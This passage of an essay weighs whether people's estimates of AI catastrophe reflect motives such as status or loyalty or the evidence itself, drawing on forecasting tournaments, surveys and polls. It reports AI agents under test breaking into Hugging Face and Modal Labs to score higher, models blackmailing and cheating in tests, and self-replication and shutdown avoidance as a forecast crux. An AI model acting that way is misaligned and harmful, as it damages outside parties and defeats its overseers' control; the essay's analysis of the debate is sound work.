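Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Someone who gives a high estimate to keep the respect of worried friends should be reluctant to lower it, so the reductions count slightly against that explanation. But someone who moves from 25% to 20% is still clearly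 worried and would probably keep their friends' respect. Nobody in the study gave an estimate near 99%, so we learn little from it about people who do.

The failure to agree is weak evidence of contrarian or status motives, because opponents who collaborate often fail to agree. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had worked with their academic opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

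Two people can interpret new evidence in the same way and still end up further apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried researcher puts it at 25%. Both read a report whose findings they consider three times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The sceptic should move to 0.3% and the researcher to 50%. The gap between them roughly doubles in percentage points, although neither has favoured their own side.

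### Whether people knew the other side's arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: people had not understood or engaged with the other side's arguments, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer term, or had different outlooks on matters beyond AI. None of these involves motives such as contrarianism or status-seeking, so the more of the disagreement they explain, the less remains for motives to explain.

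The team found moderate evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other's arguments. At the end of the project, it asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' case largely matched what those opponents said. Both groups mentioned, for example, that killing everyone would be hard and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned participants' argument that humanity's survival depends on many things going right.

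People who reject arguments to protect their standing may never learn them properly, so we would expect them to caricature their opponents. This study found few such caricatures. However, the researchers had chosen good communicators and stepped in when a discussion became combative, so the participants were probably fairer than most people who argue about AI. Someone can also understand an argument and still reject it out of loyalty.

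Ignorance may matter more among AI experts who have not spent 80 hours on the subject. Field e-mailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of respondents were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers. His percentages and averages suggest that the results for safety researchers come from only seven or eight people.

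Field's detailed results show that 21% of experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though in his abstract he describes them only as having heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it. A third of all respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.

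The link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern also appears in answers to specific questions. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −.23 with the opinion that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

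Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, we don't need a status motive to explain it. But his test of knowledge may partly measure contact with the rationalist community. The test included "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Most people who know this term have probably read LessWrong or talked to someone who has, and they may have made friends who worry about AI risk as well as learning the arguments. Some experts also accepted an idea without knowing its technical name. Few knew instrumental convergence well, but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

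The sceptics in the 2023 project are a counterexample to the simplest version of Field's explanation, since they learned the arguments and their median estimate stayed at about 0.1%. But most of them were generalists, and machine-learning researchers might react differently to the same arguments.

Field tested this in a small experiment by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings and asking for their opinions before and after. The readings were an excerpt by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general; and a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant, and very different readings had similar effects.

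If experts were unconcerned only because they had never encountered the arguments, the readings about danger should have worried them more than the *Wired* article did. If they were protecting their standing among sceptical colleagues, a few minutes of reading should have made little difference. The result looks more like the second prediction, but it supports the status explanation only weakly. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A researcher who has thought about AI for years may also have good reasons not to change her mind after reading one excerpt.

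Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, which could reflect his prestige or the quality of his argument. Field could have separated the two only by putting different authors' names on the same text. The survey collected no personal information, so experts were probably not pretending to be unconcerned, but their colleagues' approval could still have shaped what they sincerely believed.

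### Where the arguments diverge

Participants and organisers of the 2023 project proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and everyone made forecasts on the most promising ones. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Different expectations about the years to 2030 therefore explained little of the disagreement.

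The sceptics' expectation that they would change their minds very little doesn't show that they were stubborn. A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of moving to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If she thinks the move is more likely than that, she should raise her estimate now.

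The median sceptic gave METR's discovery a 1% chance but, if it happened, would put the risk at 1%, ten times higher than without it. Someone who dismissed the danger only to look hard-headed would gain little by saying in advance what would change his mind. But such a promise is easy to make about an event he thinks very unlikely.

The groups agreed more about the longer term. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. They disagreed most about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force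 shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned.

Many sceptics considered their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." People who wanted to ridicule the subject would not answer this way. But a defender of the loyalty explanation could reply that a person's p(doom) for this century marks which group they belong to, while their opinion about the year 2900 does not, so people could agree about the distant future without losing anyone's approval. The study can't rule this out, because participants weren't asked which answers their friends and colleagues cared about.

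Podcast guests also disagree mainly about what will happen and why. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. They extracted 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and the premises behind each. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers to find root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences.

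| Type of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | good AI systems would block attacks by bad ones | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | no complex software has stayed free of errors | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The remaining premises and disagreements concerned definitions. Causal claims and forecasts made up two-thirds of root disagreements but only about two-fifths of premises. The last two columns would match if speakers disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

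LeCun and Yampolskiy, who were among the guests, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually, so that safety measures can keep pace, and points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and argues that extinction would leave no second chance to find one.

Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and they acknowledge that people's public reasons may differ from their private ones. Their method was unlikely to detect a status motive, because a guest who dismissed the danger to win applause would still defend his opinion with forecasts and causal claims, as a sincere guest would. The host also chooses the guests, so the counts may not represent opinion beyond the podcast.

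The analysis is slightly more informative about group loyalty. If loyalty distorted how people read evidence about AI, as it may have done in the gun-ban experiment by Kahan and colleagues, we might expect frequent disputes about current facts. Such disputes were only half as common as the number of factual premises would suggest. Loyalty could still influence opinions about the future, where it is harder to prove people wrong. Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts could become conflicts of identity, but their data cannot show whether this has already happened.

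Part of the disagreement may come from how much people trust long arguments. In the 2023 project, concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrives.

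One commenter on the institute's summary thought it mattered whether concerned participants also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they trusted them only about AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another commenter replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to history. In the podcast data, pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. This difference fits the reply, but it would also fit a temperamental preference for complicated arguments, and neither study compared how the same people reasoned about an unrelated subject.

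### Following one's peers

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The sceptics' peers were superforecasters, and the concerned participants' peers were respected AI alignment researchers. The table gives group medians, so the figures in a row need not average out exactly.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | p(doom) if it happens | p(doom) if it doesn't |
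|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters change their minds | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Alignment researchers change their minds | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |

The figures imply that superforecasters would become more worried and alignment researchers less worried. The median sceptic's estimate would be fifty times higher if superforecasters changed their minds than if they did not. But for the median member of each group, learning what their peers had decided would be only 1% to 2.5% as useful as learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

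Rosenberg and colleagues guess that peers matter more as a sign of new evidence (informational influence) than for their approval (normative influence), but leave the question to future research. Both explanations predict the answers in the table, because the forecasts do not separate the peers' change of mind from the evidence that might have caused it.

The sceptics' indifference to alignment researchers may not reflect loyalty to their own group, because those researchers would be moving towards the sceptics' position, and a person already at 0.1% learns little from hearing that others have become calmer. The concerned participants' response to superforecasters is more informative. If they cared only about approval within AI safety, they should have ignored outsiders, yet their median estimate was 11 percentage points higher if superforecasters changed their minds. However, several concerned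 participants had strong forecasting records and may have wanted other forecasters' respect.

### Personality and unequal incentives

Rosenberg and colleagues' results led them to ask how far opinions about AI risk are driven by "non-epistemic factors", or influences other than evidence and argument. The institute's summary mentions personality as a possible factor. Sceptics spent more time on each question than concerned participants, were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated more by e-mail, so they may be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that concerned participants would score higher on openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity about unfamiliar ideas. The team has not tested either suggestion.

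The sceptics' diligence could result from how the team recruited them. Superforecasters earn that title through sustained effort in forecasting tournaments, and the team picked sceptics who had stood out for their reasoning in 2022. The team also gave them extra reading and meetings, which account for some of their additional hours. Even if concerned participants did score higher on openness, this would not make them contrarians, because a person can enjoy strange ideas without caring whether anyone else believes them.

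One commenter on the summary argued that the concerned side has a stronger motive to be biased. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. The commenter accepted that superforecasters might have some bias too, since one who takes pride in staying calm about dramatic predictions might not want to tell colleagues that such a prediction had persuaded him.

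The changes in the 2023 estimates give little support to the claim that concerned participants were more biased. A wish to be historically important should have discouraged them from lowering their estimates, but six of the eleven lowered them anyway. A critic could answer that their median estimate was still 20%, which is high enough to let them feel important. Choosing between these interpretations would require knowing how much the same people would have changed their estimates if they had no personal stake in the answer.

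### Accuracy on questions that events have settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Their records in this tournament therefore give no reason to trust the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk over the experts' higher ones, or the reverse.

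Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters did so more. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute's discussion of the results, gives the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% probability and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four tests of AI, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%.

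Experts did worse on climate technology because they expected faster progress than occurred. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may expect faster change in whatever technology they study, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. This tendency could explain part of the disagreement about AI risk without assuming that experts want attention.

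The institute also checked whether accuracy correlated with estimates of long-term risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If people gave high estimates because they cared more about attention than accuracy, or very low ones to look tough-minded, we might expect them to do badly on questions that events can settle, as some bold economic forecasters did. The results show no sign of either pattern.

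The short-range accuracy results are only limited evidence against explaining extreme views by motives such as status. On average, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. Skill on such questions may have little to do with skill at judging an unprecedented technology. Motives might also distort only the forecasts that nobody can check, a possibility that the tournament's long-range results weakly support. Short-range accuracy would not reveal that kind of distortion.

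The institute's comparison could also have missed poor forecasting at both extremes. If the people with the highest and lowest risk estimates forecast equally badly, while those in the middle forecast well, the two ends would offset each other and leave the correlation between risk estimates and accuracy near zero. The institute also compared the median risk estimates of more and less accurate forecasters, but these medians could be similar even if the less accurate group contained most of the people at both extremes.

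## Observations that could separate motive from argument

A person may hold an extreme view of AI risk because most people reject it (the contrarian account), because some audience rewards it (the status account), because friends and colleagues share it (the group account), or because evidence and argument persuaded them (the evidence account). More than one account can be true of the same person. An observation helps us choose between accounts only if it is more probable under one than under another.

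### A fringe worry becomes respectable

The contrarian account predicts that people will abandon a view as it becomes popular, or move to a version that is still rare. The status account predicts that they will adopt a view once it carries prestige. Under the group account, people change their views along with those around them, so two groups can move in opposite directions during the same months. The evidence account predicts that people with different friends and audiences will move in the same direction, soon after learning something relevant to the danger.

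The heads of several AI companies warned of extinction in 2023, and in 2026 some of them also came to support slowing the technology down. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often sounded like religion or science fiction. He also thought that people had since shifted too far towards talking about opportunity, and that real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

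On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that the pace of AI development might have to be limited so that society has time to prepare. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026) put the number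 of signatories at 1,324 a few days later.

A signature is weak evidence of the signatory's p(doom). The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that staff could sign the letter without endorsing any particular view of the risks, which he thinks helped attract so many of them. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race". Another, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought pacing might do more harm than good but would rather have a plan than panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

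Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gives two reasons for wanting companies to slow down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He still thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he still rejects a pause and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He has therefore accepted the case for caution but not the high-risk view.

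Critics have suggested that Amodei has motives both to exaggerate the danger of AI and to play it down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing before Anthropic's planned share listing, while others thought it far too weak. Quartz had already written that his January essay read as "a positioning statement". Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "has to take this position" that good management can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Each critic has identified a way Amodei benefits, but none has shown that he would have written something different without that benefit.

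The spread of concern about AI is a weaker test of contrarianism than it first appears. Executives and employees have accepted that AI might become dangerous, but not that doom is nearly certain. A programmer who puts the risk at 99% still disagrees with Amodei and most researchers, so a contrarian would have no reason to abandon that view yet. He might also keep it after it became the norm, if Alexander is right that contrarians can still feel contrarian at that point. A better test would be to ask people who put the risk at 10% or 20% around 2010, when even those estimates were eccentric. If contrarianism drew them in, many should by now have lost interest or raised their estimates to keep their views unusual.

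### How the public divided

American polls give the group account some support. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in both 2023 and 2026. But that share rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 percentage points among conservative Republicans, while hardly changing among moderates in both parties. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a similar pattern for concern about extinction, which rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

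Liberals and conservatives should have moved together if they had followed the same evidence, but they get their news from different places and trust different people, so they may have responded honestly to different evidence. Party loyalty also does not explain the most extreme answer well. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks down the Politico poll from September by how people had voted in 2024. On both the right and the left, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The two sides differed on the next most extreme answer, that the risk was significant, which 26% on the left and 17% on the right chose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reporting on another September poll, also found that opinions about AI did not closely follow party.

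Polls taken at different times are hard to compare when their questions differ. In an early YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The figure in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is 73%, but its pollsters asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is much easier to agree with. A contributor to *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* adds that "how concerned are you" is ambiguous, because respondents may or may not factor in how likely they think the outcome is. For example, someone who thinks extinction has a 1% chance of happening can still be very concerned about it.

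### Why 2026 is a poor experiment

To tell whether evidence or prestige changes people's estimates of AI risk, we would want a period when one changed and the other stayed the same. In the summer of 2026, both the evidence of risk and the prestige of worrying about it increased. AI agents under test broke into real companies, which was new evidence about how such systems behave, and within weeks some of the most admired people in the industry were calling for caution. If an engineer raised her estimate from 5% to 20% that August, either explanation would fit.

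By September, polls could not separate motive from argument either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The public was probably not copying people it admired, since 74% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people may believe an executive they distrust when he says something that could hurt his business.

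Two shorter periods are more promising. One is the week between OpenAI's disclosure and the employees' statement, when the evidence was public but people did not yet know how many respected colleagues were worried. Anyone who recorded estimates from the same people before 21 July, on 27 July and in August could compare the effect of the attack with the effect of the signatures.

The other is the period after 2024 when, by Amodei's account, worrying about AI went out of fashion while the technology kept improving. Status seekers should have become calmer during it, while people who followed the evidence should not have. The polling from this period is mixed. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. But YouGov found that concern about AI ending the human race was already rising during 2025,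 well before the attack. The polls asked different questions, one about general harm and the other about extinction, and neither covered the specialists whose motives critics usually question.

Surveys that question new people each time also can't show who changed their view. For example, if the number of staff holding the high-risk view rose from 20 to 30 over a year in each of two 100-person organisations, the surveys could show the same increase in both even if more people had changed their minds in one than in the other.

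| | Held the view in 2025 | Dropped it | Adopted it | Held it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First organisation | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Second organisation | 20 | 15 | 25 | 30 |

A yearly survey that sampled different staff each time would give the same result for both organisations. Following the same people would show that the first organisation persuaded ten of its staff and lost nobody, while in the second, 15 people, most of the original believers, dropped the view and 25 others adopted it. If the 15 had scored high on need for uniqueness and dropped the view as their colleagues adopted it, that would be good evidence of contrarianism. If the 25 changed their minds soon after their managers did, and changed back when their managers lost interest, the status or group account would fit better.

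Some of the change in people's stated p(doom) would be noise. People asked twice in one week may give different answers, so researchers would need to measure this ordinary variation before attributing any change to motive.

### Giving up a post or a fortune

Some people have made large sacrifices to act on their view of AI risk. If they hold that view because of the evidence, we would expect them to make such sacrifices even when nobody finds out. We would expect someone who wants status to choose sacrifices that an audience will notice and admire. Someone motivated by loyalty to a group should be more willing to give up things outside the group than their place in it, and a contrarian should find resigning less attractive once many others have resigned.

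Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is strong evidence that he believed the danger from AI was real. He later became much better known as lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, but neither the sacrifice nor the fame shows whether he wanted recognition.

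Sincerity and a wish for status can both be necessary for the same decision. A researcher might lose shares worth $1 million by resigning, but value the admiration and attention she would get at $300,000. If she thought AI posed no danger, she would stay, because $300,000 is less than she would lose. But she is frightened, and she values no longer contributing to the danger at another $900,000. The total is $1.2 million, so she resigns. Her colleagues can correctly infer that she is sincere, but she would have stayed without the admiration, because $900,000 is also less than $1 million.

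Shares are also worth less to someone who expects a catastrophe. If she can't sell $1 million in shares until 2032 and sees a 60% chance that everyone will be dead by then, their expected value to her is $400,000. This makes resigning a better signal of what she believes, because someone who believes the forecast gives up less by resigning than someone who is bluffing. It also means that outsiders who count the full $1 million overestimate her sacrifice.

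People have made great sacrifices for causes that contradict each other, so a sacrifice is weak evidence that a belief is true. But it does remove insincerity as a reason to ignore what the person says.

People can also suffer for holding the low-risk view, especially if their jobs and friendships depend on the AI safety community. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) begins with the remark that critics tell them their work will destroy the world, and one commenter on the essay thought some of the attacks on them on LessWrong had been over the top. Their choice lost them approval from one audience, but it also gave them a business that depends on AI development continuing.

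The most useful cases would be sacrifices that nobody advertised, such as declining a job offer without explanation or quietly giving away shares. These are hard to find, but a researcher could ask staff at several laboratories, in confidence, what they had turned down and whom they had told.

### Converts with nothing to prove

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. Neither was known for warning of extinction until 2023. Hinton left Google that May so he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and Bengio began writing about catastrophic risk around the same time.

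According to the evidence account, they changed their minds because of what new language models could do. If so, less famous researchers who saw the same models should also have become more worried. The timing fits, since both men spoke up within months of ChatGPT's release. Hinton said he had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to overtake people, and no longer thought so.

Countersignalling explains the same events by reputation. In 2023, mid-ranking researchers could show their competence by explaining why the fear of killer machines was naive. Nobody could think Hinton naive, so he could safely say the same things as a frightened member of the public.

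LeCun's example is a problem for both the countersignalling explanation and the evidence explanation. He had won the same prize and seen the same models as the other two, yet he went on dismissing the danger. A defender of countersignalling can say that he too gives a simple opinion, that we will just build safe machines, and is eminent enough to do so without losing status. But if the theory allows three equally eminent men to take either side, it doesn't explain why any of them chose his. The evidence explanation also needs another factor, such as the different expectations about sudden progress that separate LeCun from Yampolskiy.

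Other researchers' changing views slightly favor the evidence account. Their median estimate doubled between the last two AI Impacts surveys, so ordinary members of the profession moved in the same direction as Hinton and Bengio. Someone who only wanted to stand above them should then have started looking for a different opinion. In December 2024, Hinton told the BBC that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. That is close to the survey's mean answer, so his view was no longer far from his profession's.

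Reputation may still explain why he spoke so plainly. A junior researcher with the same estimate might have kept it to herself, since she would risk more by leaving her employer than a man of 75 does. Status would then help explain who speaks publicly, even if the evidence explains what they believe.

Bengio wrote in 2023 that researchers want to feel good about their work, and that this had earlier made it harder for him to take the danger of AI seriously. People's explanations of their own past mistakes aren't very reliable, and someone who has changed his mind has reason to find his old opinion embarrassing. Still, the bias he admitted to doesn't excuse his present view, and people make such admissions less often than they accuse others of bias.

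### Answers in private and answers for money

If people state extreme estimates to impress an audience, their answers should become more moderate when given anonymously, and more moderate still when people are paid for accuracy. The same should happen if they say these things out of loyalty without believing them. Estimates that people sincerely believe, whether because of loyalty or evidence, should not change under either condition. Contrarianism is harder to detect this way, because a person can enjoy disagreeing with the majority even in private.

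Political scientists have tested whether paying people for correct answers changes what they say about politics. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under President Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under President Reagan. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) asked questions of this kind and found that a small payment for each correct answer cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap fell by about four-fifths, which suggests that many people had been giving answers that favored their party when they did not know the correct one. *You Cannot Be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) found that payment roughly halved the partisan gap in answers about the state of the economy.

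Poll answers about extinction may contain cheering of this kind. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% thought that AI would probably drive humanity extinct. Only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% expected extinction but did not name AI, about 2% did both, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about 5% named AI. Voters who expected extinction were barely more likely than others to name AI, so many of them may not have meant the answer very seriously. But some may think that politicians can do nothing about it, or expect extinction only in the distant future.

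An experiment on AI risk could ask worried and unworried people to predict events on which they disagree, such as whether AI agents under test will break into another outside company within a year. The questions would have to be about events like these because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction. The researchers would recruit worried forum members and unworried engineers, and randomly divide each group into three. One third would give signed answers for their colleagues to read, one third would answer anonymously, and the rest would answer anonymously and be paid for accuracy.

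The payment has to reward honesty. One method pays $10 × (1 − (*p* − *x*)²), where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 20% expects to earn $8.40 by saying so, but only $6.80 by saying 60% to sound more worried. If worried people averaged 60% in signed answers and 25% in paid ones, while the engineers averaged 2% and 15%, the two camps would disagree much less than they claim to.

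The experimenters could test contrarianism by adding true information about other people's answers. They might tell half the participants that most of the public sees at least a moderate risk, and the other half that the median estimate among machine-learning researchers is 10%. Contrarians should move away from whichever view they are shown, while people who treat others' opinions as evidence should move towards it.

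Paying people for accurate answers may make them think harder, in which case their unpaid answers were careless but not insincere. Some will also give the answer they expect the payer to count as correct. Even a large difference between signed and paid answers about next year would not show how much of anyone's p(doom) is display. The 2022 forecasting tournament rewarded accuracy and the camps remained far apart, but it had no unpaid group for comparison, so we can't tell what the rewards changed.

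A bet on extinction is possible if the worried person gets the money first. Two commenters on the essay by Barnett and colleagues negotiated such a bet. The sceptic would pay $1,000 now, and the worried commenter would repay $2,000, increased in line with world stock markets, at the end of 2034 if both were still there to settle. The worried commenter should accept only if she sees at least an even chance that money will no longer matter to her by then, assuming she values $1,000 today as much as what it would grow into.

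That is not the same as an even chance of extinction, because money might also stop mattering if AI made everyone rich. The sceptic put the chance of not being repaid for ordinary reasons at about 25%, far higher than his estimate of the chance of human extinction, so the terms he would accept depended mostly on how far he trusted a stranger. The worried commenter asked for a month or two to think about the numbers.

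### What would change their minds?

People who follow the evidence should be able to say in advance which results would raise their estimate and which would lower it. Someone who follows an audience will wait to see how it reacts. A loyal member will adopt the reading of the results that the group settles on, and a contrarian will be drawn to the one most people reject.

Barnett and colleagues argue that no result could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that present training methods give AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended, and that a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues think a theory of how training works should also predict something about existing systems, and that otherwise it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not demand proof from a superintelligence,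 which does not exist yet.

Barnett and colleagues find no prediction in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that observations could test. Millions of people use chatbots every day and rarely see one plot against humanity, yet Yudkowsky and Soares regard friendly behaviour as weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in home-made cookies of plotting to poison the office. When systems do misbehave, by blackmailing someone in a test or cheating on programming tasks, Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as evidence for their view. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans also blackmail and cheat, so this behaviour is poor evidence of alien motives.

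One commenter in the discussion replies that the argument is logical and does not rest on observation. If a system would misbehave only once it was capable enough to succeed, tests on weaker systems would find nothing, so demanding them would miss the point. The same commenter complains that when researchers do produce bad behaviour in a test, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. In the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commenter objects that Amodei treats part of the high-risk case as a hidden assumption, and calls it a carefully argued conclusion. These replies show that a claim can be reasonable without being testable today, but not how its supporters would find out if it were wrong.

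Others thought the critics had picked an argument that was too easy to attack. They said a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous, so the case for worry does not depend on alien preferences. A defender of the essay answered that this is a different argument from the one in the book. Both points are reasonable, and together they show a problem for anyone testing the high-risk view. If its supporters can switch to another argument whenever one fails, evidence against each argument will not change their estimate of the risk.

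Yudkowsky and Soares cannot consistently claim that unfriendly behaviour supports their theory while friendly behaviour is no evidence against it. If friendly behaviour were equally probable under their theory and its rival, unfriendly behaviour would be too. They can still hold that friendliness is weak evidence against their theory and misbehaviour strong evidence for it. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of passing some test under their theory and a 99% chance under the rival. A failure is then five times as probable under their theory (5% against 1%), while a pass lowers its odds by only 4%. But 39 independent passes would cancel one failure. Millions of polite conversations with the same chatbot are not independent, so the two sides would need to agree on how many independent passes they count as.

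A prediction supports a theory only if people without the theory would not have made it. A commenter recalled someone saying that Yudkowsky's institute deserved credit for foreseeing how today's systems go wrong, and objected that researchers had noticed such failures before the institute existed. In a 1998 experiment, for example, a program rewarded for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles, because nothing penalised it for riding away from the goal.

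The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to find an event that one side did not expect. People who hold the high-risk view can say that the agents pursued a goal nobody had given them and ignored the limits on their actions. But the attack also fits the theory of Barnett and colleagues. They had listed reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its makers wanted, among the most plausible risks, and the agents broke in to score higher on a test.

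Their own view, that the risk is low, should also be testable. They argue that engineers will make AI safe the way they made cars and aircraft safe, by releasing successive versions, observing problems and correcting them. Evidence against this would include failures that return in more harmful forms after each correction, or a system that behaves well in every test and then does great damage in use. If defenders of the low-risk view treat every new incident, however serious, as just another problem to fix, their theory is as hard to refute as the one they criticise.

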